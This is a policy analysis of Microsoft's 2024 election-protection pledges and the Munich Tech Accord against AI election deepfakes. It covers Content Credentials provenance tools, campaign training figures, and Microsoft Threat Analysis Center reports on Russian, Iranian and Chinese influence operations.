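# Microsoft's 2024 election pledges, the Munich Tech Accord and the role of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center

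## What Microsoft and the other companies promised, November 2023 to February 2024

On 7 November 2023, Microsoft announced the Election Protection Commitments, five steps to help protect the elections of 2024. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, set them out in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*. On 16 February 2024, Microsoft and 19 other technology companies signed the broader Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections ("the Munich accord") at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of heads of state and of military and intelligence officials. The accord deals with AI-made audio, video and images that could mislead voters. Both sets of promises are voluntary. Microsoft gave its Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks covert propaganda by foreign states, a role in carrying out both.

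### An election year and two audio fakes

More people were due to vote in 2024 than in any earlier year, though the counts vary widely. Smith and Hutson wrote of more than two billion people. The companies in Munich spoke of more than four billion, in over 40 countries. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), posted on the day of the signing, Smith counted more than 65 nations voting between March and December alone. Convincing fakes had also become cheap to make. Smith said Microsoft's AI for Good Lab had spent less than $20 on computing time to make videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, languages he barely speaks.

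Two cases kept coming up in discussion of the accord. One was an audio clip that spread in September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place, but tens of thousands of people heard the recording, according to Kőváry Sólymos's *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (2023). It surfaced during the pre-election "silence period", when the media may not discuss the campaign. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, and some commentators called it the first election swung by deepfakes. De Nadal and Jančárik thought this reductive in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024). Fico's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the polls probably understated his support, and years of pro-Russian messaging had already found an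 audience in a country where 18% of people trusted their government. These are good reasons to doubt that the clip decided the election, but they don't rule out that it moved some votes.

The other case was in the United States, where 9,581 automated calls went out to likely Democratic voters on 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire presidential primary. A cloned voice of President Biden told them to "save your vote for the November election". According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the federal agency that regulates American telephone networks, the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script. An acquaintance received $150 for making the recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company that signed the Munich accord a few weeks later. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for sending the calls under a false caller ID. A state jury later acquitted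 him of all criminal charges, as New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

MTAC mainly tracks a different kind of deception, the influence operation, which is an organised, usually covert effort by a state or its proxies to sway opinion in another country. Microsoft added staff for this work by buying Miburo, a firm whose researchers traced such campaigns in 16 languages (Microsoft, 2022). By 2023, Miburo's founder, Clint Watts, was MTAC's general manager. The unit's analysts look for what they call an "actor", a set of accounts, websites or blogs that share techniques and infrastructure and push one message at a particular audience. They judge an actor's impact by how many people its content reaches, how sensitive the subject and timing are, and how long the content keeps circulating. Microsoft's *5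 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* gives MTAC's estimate that about 5% of actors account for 95% of the impact. MTAC also tracks malicious uses of AI, but its remit includes influence operations that don't use AI.

### Microsoft's five commitments

As a first step, Microsoft promised candidates and campaigns a tool called Content Credentials as a Service. It would let a campaign attach cryptographically signed data to an image or video to show who made it, when and how, and whether anyone had changed it since. Microsoft planned to release the tool in spring 2024 as a private preview, a trial for selected users, starting with political campaigns. In February, Smith narrowed the date to March.

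Microsoft also promised political campaigns a new Campaign Success Team, based in its philanthropic arm, that would advise them on dealing with AI, countering influence campaigns and protecting the authenticity of their own material. It would continue to promote two existing security offerings, M365 for Campaigns and AccountGuard. Microsoft did not say when the team would start, how many campaigns it would serve or in which countries.

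Microsoft promised election authorities an Election Communications Hub, open to "democratic governments around the world". In the days and weeks before each country's elections, officials with a major security problem would be able to use it to reach Microsoft's security and support teams quickly. In the United States, the hub built on Azure for Elections, an existing service for state and local agencies.

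As its fourth step, Microsoft said it would "use our voice as a company" to support laws that protect campaigns and elections from deepfakes and other harmful uses of new technology. The same day, it endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US Senate bill from Senators Klobuchar, Collins, Hawley and Coons. The bill would prohibit using AI to make materially deceptive content about federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms. Microsoft could keep this promise by speaking up, whether or not Congress passed a law.

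Microsoft's fifth and last step concerned voters. Bing, its search engine, would direct queries about how to vote to reputable sites, and would promote trusted news sources with three partners: the National Association of State Election Directors, the Spanish news agency EFE and Reporters Without Borders. The promise about MTAC is in the last two sentences of the paragraph on Bing. Microsoft "will also publish regular reports on foreign malign influence", and it released the first that day as a baseline for the election season.

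Smith and Hutson added MTAC's reporting to a promise about search results, without a heading of its own, so it is easy to miss. They presented it as information for the public, not as a service to campaigns or officials. They called the reports "regular" but set no interval, so it is hard to say how many would have been too few.

### The text of the Munich accord

The accord is short, and most of the argument about it concerns its wording. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines Deceptive AI Election Content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that deceptively fake or alter how candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" look, sound or act, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. The definition excludes written text, so AI-written posts with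 the wrong polling date would not count. It also excludes videos doctored without AI, although the companies acknowledged that such "cheapfakes" can serve the same purposes.

The accord's scope is narrower still. It covers only content that people create with the signatories' "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models", or spread on their large social and publishing platforms. It excludes models and demos intended for research or mainly for business-to-business use. The business exclusion matters more for Microsoft than for most signatories. Copilot, Bing's image tools and LinkedIn all seem to be covered. It is less clear whether Azure, the cloud service on which Microsoft hosts AI models, is covered, and the accord provides no test for deciding.

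The companies then listed seven goals: prevention, provenance (a record of where a piece of media came from), detection, "responsive protection", evaluation, public awareness and resilience. Qualifiers run through the list. Prevention means "reasonable precautions", and provenance signals go on content "where appropriate and technically feasible". In pursuit of these goals the companies committed themselves to eight steps "through 2024", with no clause on renewal. In plain words, they would:

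1. develop and implement technology against the fakes, for example watermarks, signed metadata or software that recognises AI-made images;
2. assess the AI models in scope for the risk that people will make such fakes with them;
3. seek to detect the fakes on their own public platforms;
4. seek to "appropriately address" the ones they detect, with regard for satire, art, education, documentary and political expression;
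5. share best practices with one another, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals;
6. tell the public how they deal with the fakes;
7. keep up contact with civil society groups, academics and other experts;
8. support efforts to make the public aware of the problem and more resilient to it.

None of the commitments on the list is legally binding, and some are weaker than others. "Developing and implementing" technology, "assessing" models and "providing transparency" are things a company either does or fails to do. But the companies promised only to be "seeking to" detect and respond to fakes, the commitments that would matter most to a voter about to see one. A platform that searched half-heartedly and found little could still claim to have kept its word. The text also requires no particular response to a fake, saying only that a response "may include" measures such as published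 policies or added context.

The firmest wording in the commitments, "developing and implementing", is followed by three sub-points that open with the weaker phrases "supporting", "continuing to invest" and "working toward". One of the seven goals was for the companies to collectively evaluate their experiences and outcomes, but none of the eight commitments requires them to do so. The press release, AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), added the condition that the commitments apply "where they are relevant" to the services each company provides.

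The first 20 signatories included makers of generative tools, such as OpenAI, Adobe, Stability AI and ElevenLabs, and owners of large platforms, such as Meta, TikTok, Snap and X. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to every signatory on 14 May 2024, the Office of Senator Warner (2024) counted 26. The newcomers were Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG, NetApp and TrueMedia. The Munich Security Conference's page, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, lists 27. Zefr was apparently the last to join. Its notice, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), is dated October 2024 but does not give the date Zefr signed. Three of the 27 are Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, is not on the list.

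### How the two sets of promises fit together

On the day of the signing, Smith sorted the eight commitments into three "buckets": making it harder to produce deepfakes with legitimate tools, detecting and responding to deepfakes, and building transparency and public resilience. He went further than the accord, which commits signatories only to addressing deceptive AI election content appropriately, by saying Microsoft would "remove and ban" it from LinkedIn, its gaming network and other relevant services. He also promised a published policy, an appeals process for users who thought a removal was mistaken, and a new annual transparency report. Microsoft immediately opened a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves. Smith brought MTAC into Microsoft's plans for the accord by assigning it and the AI for Good Lab to detect deepfakes on the internet, although the accord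 itself gives no role to such a unit.

The November commitments and the accord both cover provenance, and Microsoft could count the Content Credentials tool towards both. In November, Microsoft named specific products and the people who would receive them, so an outsider can check whether it created the tool, the team and the hub. It set no targets for how many campaigns or governments would use them. The accord names aims but lets each company decide how to meet them, which makes it much harder to say what would count as a breach.

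The accord and MTAC also cover different dangers. The accord applies to AI fakes from any source, while MTAC follows state operations whether or not they use AI. Kramer's robocall would fit the accord's definition but fall outside MTAC's work, because it came from an American consultant who hired an acquaintance to clone a voice. A fake news site run by a foreign government with human writers would fall within MTAC's work but outside the accord. A Russian state-backed group's AI-made video of a candidate would fall under both.

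The accord also did not oblige anyone to publish threat reports like MTAC's. Its transparency commitment concerns how a company deals with the fakes, "for instance, by publishing the policies", so a signatory could fulfil it without naming a foreign operation. MTAC's reports can serve as evidence of openness under the accord, but Microsoft had promised them on its own three months earlier.

### First reactions

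The companies defended the loose wording as necessary for acting together. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson, in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), that each company "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that nobody was trying to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". He told another reporter that AI content spreads quickly between platforms, so the industry's defences are only as strong as its collective effort. O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped to win over such a diverse group. They considered X's signing one of the day's biggest surprises, since Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. They also called the accord "largely symbolic" and noted that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes.

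Bond (2024), in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, found that the agreement mostly described work already under way, such as labelling AI images. She linked its caution about removing content to political pressure. Republican-aligned critics had been pressing the platforms in Congress and the courts over their handling of election falsehoods, and some companies had retreated.

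Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gave the companies credit for signing but expected stronger language. In Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections*, Orey objected to the verb: "Seeking is one thing, doing is another." Advocacy groups were harsher. Nora Benavidez of Free Press told Common Dreams that companies pledge themselves to vague standards at every election "and then fail to fully deliver". Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen, quoted by Saliba in *Tech giants come together to combat deceptive deepfakes ahead of 2024 elections* (2024), wanted companies to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video, until adequate safeguards existed.

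The Brussels think tank Bruegel took the companies' side, with reservations, in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024). It called complaints about vagueness and missing enforcement "valid, but also beside the point". It argued that nobody could yet describe a complete solution, and that even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections. Firms without staff or research in the field could do little new engineering in the months available, but they could still share good practice and be open about their own practices.

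The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, accepted that the accord could make a real difference if companies followed through. It regretted that the accord did not cover text, and noted that anyone can strip out the most widely used provenance marks in seconds. It objected mainly that nobody would be able to tell whether companies had followed through, because the accord sets no benchmarks and does not require them to report. Half of the signatories had made similar promises to the White House the summer before, and the public had no way to judge whether those promises were kept. The center asked for monthly reports that give figures on staff, spending, risk assessments and removed content, and disclose any use of the companies' AI systems by state actors.

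Bruegel's point about time is a fair response to those who wanted binding rules in February 2024, but a weaker one to the Brennan Center, because the companies could have included a reporting schedule in a voluntary agreement without new technology or legislation. Microsoft made a similar commitment on the day it signed, when it promised its own annual report.

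## What Microsoft delivered to campaigns, election officials and voters in 2024

By the time Americans voted in November 2024, Microsoft had delivered something under each of its pledges to campaigns, election officials and voters. It had released a tool for signing photos and videos, set up a team to advise campaigns, given election authorities a direct line to its security staff, and put official voting information into Bing. It is much harder to establish how much people used them, because most of the figures are self-reported with no outside check, and some conflict.

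### How Content Credentials work

The signing tool attaches Content Credentials, which follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded in 2021. A credential is a package of data, known as a manifest, that normally travels inside the image, video or audio file. In its specification, C2PA gives every manifest three parts:

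1. Assertions, which are statements about the file. One must list actions such as "created" or "edited". Another must hold a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from the file's data. If anyone changes the picture, the hash comes out different, so it ties the manifest to that exact file.
2. A claim, which gathers the assertions together.
3. A signature on the claim, made with a private key that only the signer holds. A certificate links the key to a named person or organisation, much as a certificate tells a web browser that it has reached a bank's real website.

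A viewing tool then computes the hash again and compares it with the recorded one, checks the signature against the certificate, and looks up whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted authorities. C2PA kept that list internally and unofficially until it opened a public certification programme, which C2PA (2025) described as recent in September 2025. The 2024 campaigns therefore used the system while its rules on whom to trust were unfinished.

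If a campaign signs a photo of its candidate at a rally and posts the file on its website, a voter can use a checker to confirm that the holder of the campaign's certificate signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The checker cannot show whether the crowd was as large as the framing suggests, or whether the picture is a real photograph, because a campaign could also sign an AI-made image. C2PA acknowledges that a valid credential shows that the provenance data is intact and comes from a trusted signer, but not whether the data is true.

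Now a staff member crops the photo. If the editing software supports the standard, it records the crop in a second manifest, with a new hash and signature, and keeps the first manifest as an "ingredient". A checker can then show who signed each version and what edits the software recorded between them. Software that doesn't support the standard may drop the manifest, or keep it even though it no longer matches the file. If the old manifest is still there, the check fails, which proves that the file has changed since the campaign signed it, but not whether someone trimmed an edge, swapped the candidate's face or merely compressed the file.

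Finally, a supporter posts a screenshot of the cropped photo. The screenshot is a new file without the manifest, so the checker finds no credential. Most deepfakes and most genuine pictures also lack credentials because their makers never signed them. A missing credential therefore doesn't show whether a picture is genuine.

### The objection that anyone can strip them

The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out authentication tools to combat AI-powered election disinformation* also raises the Brennan Center's complaint that provenance marks are easily stripped. Marks are often lost without anyone trying to remove them, because social media platforms resize and recompress uploads. C2PA acknowledges that older platforms routinely remove or corrupt credentials in the process.

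C2PA's solution is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and give people a way to find it. The signer can add an invisible watermark that links the picture to the stored copy. Otherwise, software can compute a "fingerprint" from the picture's content and search for a match, but matches are approximate and C2PA recommends that a person review them. In the rally example, either method might reconnect the screenshot with the campaign's original. Both methods are optional, and they only help if the signer stored the manifest.

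Microsoft's researchers tested these methods and concluded in *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (February 2026) that a manifest from a high-security signing environment can support high-confidence checks, and that linking it to an invisible watermark extends this to many more files. Fingerprints can't provide that confidence, and neither can credentials from an ordinary offline camera. The researchers also described attacks that make authentic content look synthetic and vice versa. For example, someone might make a trivial AI edit to a genuine photo so that it gets an AI label. For a campaign, this could be worse than losing the credential, because voters would have a reason to disbelieve a real picture.

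Platforms can also read credentials at upload and show viewers a label, so that nobody has to download a file and check it. This works only if the credential survives until the upload and the platform takes part.

The best argument for credentials is that they help people who want to be believed. Although forgers won't sign their fakes, candidates and election offices have good reason to keep signed originals. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cite Los Angeles County's registrar, who reported that people had used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary. An office that had signed its footage could show which version was its own, but voters would still have to see the correction and care about it. Credentials would not have helped against Kramer's robocalls in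 New Hampshire, which reached people as ordinary phone calls with no file to check.

### The Content Integrity tools and their users

Microsoft renamed the promised service and released it as a set of Content Integrity tools. American campaigns had access first. On 22 April 2024, in Microsoft's *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections*, the company opened the trial to political parties in the EU and news organisations worldwide, free of charge "through 2024". The set had three parts:

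- a private web application in which campaigns, newsrooms and election officials could add credentials to their own material;
- a private phone app that signs photos, video and audio at the moment of capture, built with Truepic, a maker of authenticating camera software that had also signed the Munich accord;
- a public website where anyone could check a file for credentials.

Microsoft had promised the signing tool for spring and roughly kept to that date. The phone app may have come later. Brad Smith told the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 September that the app had "now launched" on Android and Apple devices (Smith, 2024, *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*).

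Parties in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States could apply for Microsoft's tools for signing their own material. Election authorities elsewhere could use the tools too, but campaigns there apparently could not. India, Mexico and South Africa all voted in 2024, and Microsoft briefed parties there about deepfakes, but it doesn't seem to have offered them the tools.

In its reply to Senator Warner's May 2024 letter, Microsoft said it also added Content Credentials to all images generated by Bing Image Creator, Microsoft Designer and Copilot, and by the image tools it sells to businesses through Azure OpenAI. The accord arguably did not require credentials for the Azure tools, because of its business exclusion. LinkedIn began to show a "Cr" icon on images and videos uploaded with credentials, and members can click the icon to see where the file came from. Microsoft later called LinkedIn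 the first major platform to display credentials. TikTok made a similar claim in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, a September 2024 collection of signatories' reports.

Microsoft has not said how many campaigns joined the trial, how many files they signed or how many people used the public checker. It seems to have named only one adopter, Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes. His office announced a pilot with Microsoft and Truepic in January 2025, two months after the presidential election. According to Truepic, staff used the tools to photograph the opening day of the state legislature. Matthew Masterson, Microsoft's director of information integrity, told the Brennan Center this was the first time a chief election official had used credentials to vouch for information from his office. If Masterson was right, no chief election official had done so during the elections Microsoft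 built the tool for.

Other signatories named users from 2024. Adobe said it had helped the American party conventions add credentials to official campaign material, and Truepic had equipped the Carter Center's election monitors in Venezuela. Some campaigns may well have used Microsoft's tools without publicizing it, but there is no public evidence that voters saw the results.

### Support for campaigns and election officials

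The Campaign Success Team handled applications for the signing tool and advised campaigns on AI and security. Microsoft's staff also ran training sessions on how opponents might use deepfakes against a candidate, what the company was doing about deepfakes and what campaigns could do themselves. They held sessions at both American party conventions and trained the state party chairs. Microsoft offered these services free where the law allowed.

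Microsoft gave three different accounts of how many people it trained. The first, given to Senator Warner, was a forecast for the period between the signing of the Munich Tech Accord and the US election. Smith gave the second to the Senate, and Masterson gave the third to the Brennan Center after the elections.

| Date of statement | Sessions | Participants | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (forecast) | "hundreds" | nearly 1,000 | four continents |
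| September 2024 | more than 150 | more than 4,700 | 23 countries |
| January 2025 | "hundreds" | over 3,000 | more than 20 countries |

The forecast unsurprisingly turned out too low. The drop from 4,700 in September to "over three thousand" in January is stranger, since a final total should not be smaller than a running count taken seven weeks before the US election. Both figures could technically be correct, but few companies would understate their work that much. Microsoft may have counted different things. Smith's passage covered "political stakeholders" and included public education sessions, while Masterson referred to deepfake training for parties and campaigns. Neither explained the count. The accord's progress update repeats the September figures, but Microsoft wrote that entry itself, so it isn't a second source. The safest reading is that Microsoft trained a few thousand people,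 but the figures don't show how many campaigns they came from or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

Microsoft told Warner that it had created the Election Communications Hubs, its direct line for election authorities. It didn't name the governments that used them or say how many problems they reported. Microsoft had originally offered the hubs to "democratic governments around the world". Its *Canada is Heading into a Federal Election* (2025) describes a narrower offer, open to Microsoft customers who work for election bodies and to national or provincial parties that use the company's products.

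The figures for Microsoft's security services are firmer, but they include work from before the pledges. AccountGuard, which is free to users of Microsoft's cloud email, warns customers when state-backed hackers threaten their email accounts. It also covers the personal accounts of election staff and their immediate families. By September 2024, Smith said, it protected more than 5.4 million mailboxes and was available in 35 countries. Those mailboxes belong to "high-risk users" of all kinds, so the figure overstates what Microsoft did for elections. Azure for Elections, which reviews the security and capacity of systems such as voter registration databases, had helped more than half of US states since 2018.

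In February, Microsoft opened a page where candidates could report deepfakes that were already circulating. Ordinary users could also use it to report AI-made falsehoods about how, when or where to vote. The page covered only Microsoft's own consumer services, such as LinkedIn and Xbox, where election fakes were less likely to spread than on the big social networks or by phone. Microsoft's accounts to Warner, the Senate and the Brennan Center do not include the number of reports it received or items it removed. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether there was little to report or few people knew about the page.

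Microsoft's AI for Good Lab also trained models to detect synthetic images and videos, using about 200,000 real and AI-made examples. In April 2024 the company partnered with TrueMedia, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni that gave journalists, governments and civil society groups free detection tools. Microsoft contributed classifiers, data and staff. In its Senate testimony, Microsoft gave no accuracy figures for its own models and no count of the election fakes they caught.

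### Reaching voters

In May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI launched a $2 million fund to teach voters and vulnerable communities about AI. With money from the fund, AARP's technology service for older adults trained 93 partner organisations and made ten smaller grants across eight states. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, used its grant to train election authorities from 26 countries in Asia-Pacific and the Balkans. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, used its grant to publish ten case studies on synthetic media. The fund also paid for teaching materials from C2PA, which Microsoft helped found and whose standard Microsoft's products use.

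Much of this work came too late for the 2024 elections. C2PA's materials were due in February 2025, and International IDEA planned to hold training for about 40 more countries in the first half of that year. A separate Microsoft grant helped WITNESS, a human rights group, train journalists and fact-checkers before the 2024 elections in Ghana, Georgia and Venezuela.

The public awareness campaign, "Check. Recheck. Vote.", ran in all 27 EU countries before the European Parliament elections, and then in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its advice was to look for trustworthy sources and pause before sharing, and it included a "Real or Not" quiz on spotting AI-made images. By September Microsoft reported almost three million "engagements", fewer than one per hundred people reached, from campaigns outside the United States that had reached more than 350 million people.

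The final American figures go further because they include something voters did. Masterson reported more than 30 million impressions and more than 20,000 visits to official election websites. An impression means only that a message appeared on a screen, and one person can account for many without reading any of them. The visits are a better measure. There was roughly one for every 1,500 impressions, which may be normal for online advertising, and some visitors presumably found a polling place or a deadline they needed. But 20,000 visits is a small number in an election with more than 150 million voters, and the count doesn't show whether anyone became better at recognising a deepfake.

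Bing was probably the more useful channel, since it reached people who were already looking for information. For questions about voting, it used official election websites for every US state and territory, supplied by the National Association of State Election Directors. Before the European elections, Bing added links to European Parliament sources in the EU's 24 official languages. Microsoft gave no traffic figures for either.

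### The bill that Microsoft endorsed

Microsoft kept its promise to speak up for legislation. In September 2024, Smith asked the Senate to pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, and also called for a federal law against deepfake fraud and a requirement that AI providers label synthetic content. Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024) records that the committee had approved the bill on 15 May 2024. According to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*, Senator Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, had objected in terms similar to her party's wider complaint that rules on political disinformation violate free speech. The bill advanced no further and lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

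Klobuchar reintroduced the bill on 31 March 2025 with four co-sponsors from both parties, and it went back to the Rules Committee. In June 2026 LegiScan's page on the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) still listed no further action. By August there was also a House version from Representative Julie Johnson, which appears in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Neither chamber seems to have passed the bill by December 2026, and it will lapse again when this Congress ends in January.

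The states have moved faster, and Powers Gardner and Cleland count 31 with laws on election deepfakes. They think many of these laws are poorly targeted, because a narrow definition of AI lets a deceiver switch to another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. Their objection also applies to the federal bill, since it covers AI-generated media but not the same lie made by hand.

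### What remains in late 2026

Two weeks before the November 2026 US midterms, senior Democrats in Congress warned technology companies of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). Microsoft's older security services have lasted best. The company has extended AccountGuard to Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, according to Microsoft's *Tech for Society*, and has also given it to the Philippine election commission. It still offers security support to election offices and campaigns, and says it promotes voter education in its products. But by June 2026 it was describing its 2024 commitments in the past tense.

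Microsoft's web page *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI* still had a contact link for the Campaign Success Team in May 2026, though that is weak evidence of how many people work on the team. Microsoft offered the Election Communications Hub, the "Real or Not" quiz and Bing's voting information for Canada's 2025 election. It is unclear whether the hub operated for the 2026 midterms.

Microsoft still had a public checker in August 2026, but it checked whether Microsoft's own AI systems had created or modified an uploaded file, whereas the 2024 website looked for Content Credentials from any source. The free trial of the signing application for campaigns was due to run only through 2024, but Arizona used the tools in January 2025. Microsoft left them out when it listed its services for Canadian campaigns that March, and it doesn't appear to have announced either a permanent version or an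 end to the trial.

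## What MTAC reported on foreign influence, and how that served the pledges

MTAC published five reports on the 2024 US presidential election, starting in November 2023 and ending two weeks before the vote. Its analysts considered Russia the main threat throughout. They found Iranian hackers targeting a presidential campaign, and Chinese accounts that posted a lot but mostly reached few people. They also concluded that AI fakes were having less effect than cruder ones. US agencies later supported several of MTAC's main attributions, but MTAC never measured whether any of these operations changed a vote.

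### Five reports in a year

The first report, Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), was largely a forecast. MTAC called Russia the "most committed and capable threat" because the result would affect American support for Ukraine, but it had seen little Russian activity so far. Its best evidence was a network of social media accounts left over from a 2020 operation that the FBI had reportedly tied to Yevgeny Prigozhin's Russian "troll farm". The network had turned to the 2024 race within two weeks of the first primary debate. MTAC expected Iran to start late and to combine hacking with propaganda. Chinese accounts were already posing as Americans but had not drawn much of an audience. MTAC had watched Russian groups' fake news videos grow more sophisticated since July, and it predicted that these groups would use AI more.

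By April, Russia's efforts to influence the US election had begun in earnest, though more slowly than in 2016 or 2020. In Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), MTAC described a campaign to turn Americans against aid to Ukraine. A group it calls Storm-1516 would have a supposed whistleblower tell a false story, then have seemingly unconnected websites repeat it, until Americans shared it without knowing its origin. Chinese groups used AI images more than Russian groups did. MTAC reproduced two posts from Chinese accounts, each with about 3,000 views. Iran had so far done little to influence the election.

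That changed in Microsoft's August report, *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024). In June, hackers from the intelligence arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used a former senior adviser's email account to send a malicious link to a high-ranking official of a presidential campaign that MTAC didn't name. Another group linked to the Guards had got into a county government account in a swing state, though the election may not have been the reason. MTAC had correctly forecast Iran's methods but had expected the operations "much closer to Election Day".

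Iran also ran four websites disguised as American news outlets, aimed at voters on the left and right. Their operators apparently used AI to rewrite articles stolen from real publications. The Munich accord, which excludes written text, would not have covered this. Storm-1516 had shifted its focus from Ukraine to the election, and Chinese accounts were posing as students at campus protests over Gaza. MTAC judged that the AI material it had found from one Russian and one Chinese group had "limited to no impact", and that many groups were returning to older methods.

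The September report, Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), dealt mainly with Russia's switch from attacking President Biden to attacking Vice President Harris. MTAC said three Russian groups had switched together, and that Russian groups had also converged on the Democratic candidate late in the two previous elections. From this it inferred that the order came from the top of the Kremlin. The inference is weaker than it looks, because once Harris replaced Biden, anyone trying to damage the Democrats had to change targets, with or without an order. MTAC also gave examples of attacks on Harris for only two of the three groups. It wrote little about AI, mainly that it helped Rybar, a Russian military blogging operation, produce more material. MTAC expected more Iranian hacking, and noted that one Chinese group had begun to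 reach larger audiences with short videos.

MTAC published its last report before the vote, Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), in October. It described a Russian deepfake of Harris and evidence that an Iranian group had probed election-related websites in swing states that spring. Chinese accounts had turned to attacking Republicans in Congress who had criticised Beijing. Their campaign against Senator Marsha Blackburn got almost no response from real users. MTAC expected AI-generated content to make up only a small part of the false material in the final days.

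### Why MTAC expected crude fakes to matter more

MTAC made its main judgement about AI in April, predicting that "the simplest manipulations, not the most complex employment of AI" would probably have the most impact. Fake news stories carrying a real outlet's logo had drawn several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video it had assessed. People had seen so much real footage of world leaders that they quickly noticed when a video looked wrong, and they could point it out to one another on social media.

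MTAC did not conclude that AI was harmless. It thought AI fakes were more likely to deceive people under some conditions:

- the maker adds a little AI to genuine material, instead of fabricating everything;
- the fake is audio, which is cheaper to make and has fewer visible flaws;
- people encounter it alone, for example on the phone;
- it arrives during a crisis or breaking news;
- it shows someone unfamiliar, such as a local election worker.

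The Biden robocall in New Hampshire met the second and third of these conditions, although it imitated one of the most familiar voices in the country. MTAC's own example of persuasive audio was the 2023 Slovak clip, which it mistakenly said circulated during a presidential election.

Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024), a summary of MTAC's April report on East Asia, says Taiwan's January 2024 election was the first time the company had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. On election day, a Chinese group known as Spamouflage posted audio, probably made with AI, of the businessman Terry Gou endorsing another candidate. Gou had left the race in November. YouTube removed the audio before it spread widely. Techdirt's *Microsoft warns that China wants to use AI to disrupt elections* (2024) complains that Microsoft's warning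 about future elections ignored how little the Taiwan effort had achieved. The complaint is only partly fair, because Microsoft had reported YouTube's quick removal and said such content was unlikely to affect election results.

The evidence from the American campaign is mostly about reach. These are the clearest figures from MTAC's September and October reports and from Smith's Senate testimony of 18 September:

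| Russian video | How it was made | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Ukrainian soldiers" burn an effigy of Trump | Staged | Several million impressions |
| "Harris supporters" attack a Trump supporter | Staged | At least 5 million impressions |
| Harris blamed for a hit-and-run | Staged, with an actor | Reportedly over 2 million views in a week |
| Harris mocks the attempts to kill Trump | AI voice on a video of Harris | Tens of thousands of views on X |
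| Man accuses Tim Walz of sexual assault | Manipulated, method uncertain | Nearly 5 million views on X in under a day |

The staged videos clearly did better than the Harris deepfake. But one deepfake is a small sample, and the staged videos came from Storm-1516, which had its own websites and allies to spread them. Their reach may owe more to that network than to how they were made. The Walz video is a bigger problem for MTAC's conclusion. It had the fastest reported spread of the five, and MTAC acknowledged that other researchers were unsure how it had been manipulated. If its makers used AI, then one of the campaign's most successful fakes was made with AI.

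### How the reports served Microsoft's promises

With these five reports, Microsoft kept its November 2023 promise to publish regularly on foreign influence. The gap between reports shrank from five months to about five weeks as the vote approached. All five were about the United States, although the promise came with a programme for elections around the world. MTAC also published on East Asia and the Paris Olympics, and Smith told the Senate that Microsoft was helping Moldova's government identify Russian operations before its October vote.

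In April, MTAC also said its tracking of foreign states helped Microsoft keep its Munich accord promises to find and deal with deepfakes, and was part of the company's wider work for democratic institutions. Smith told the Senate that MTAC was helping the AI for Good Lab identify synthetic content, as he had promised in February. Analysts who know a group's habits can add context that a detection model lacks, but Microsoft did not say how often the two teams worked on the same file or what happened afterwards.

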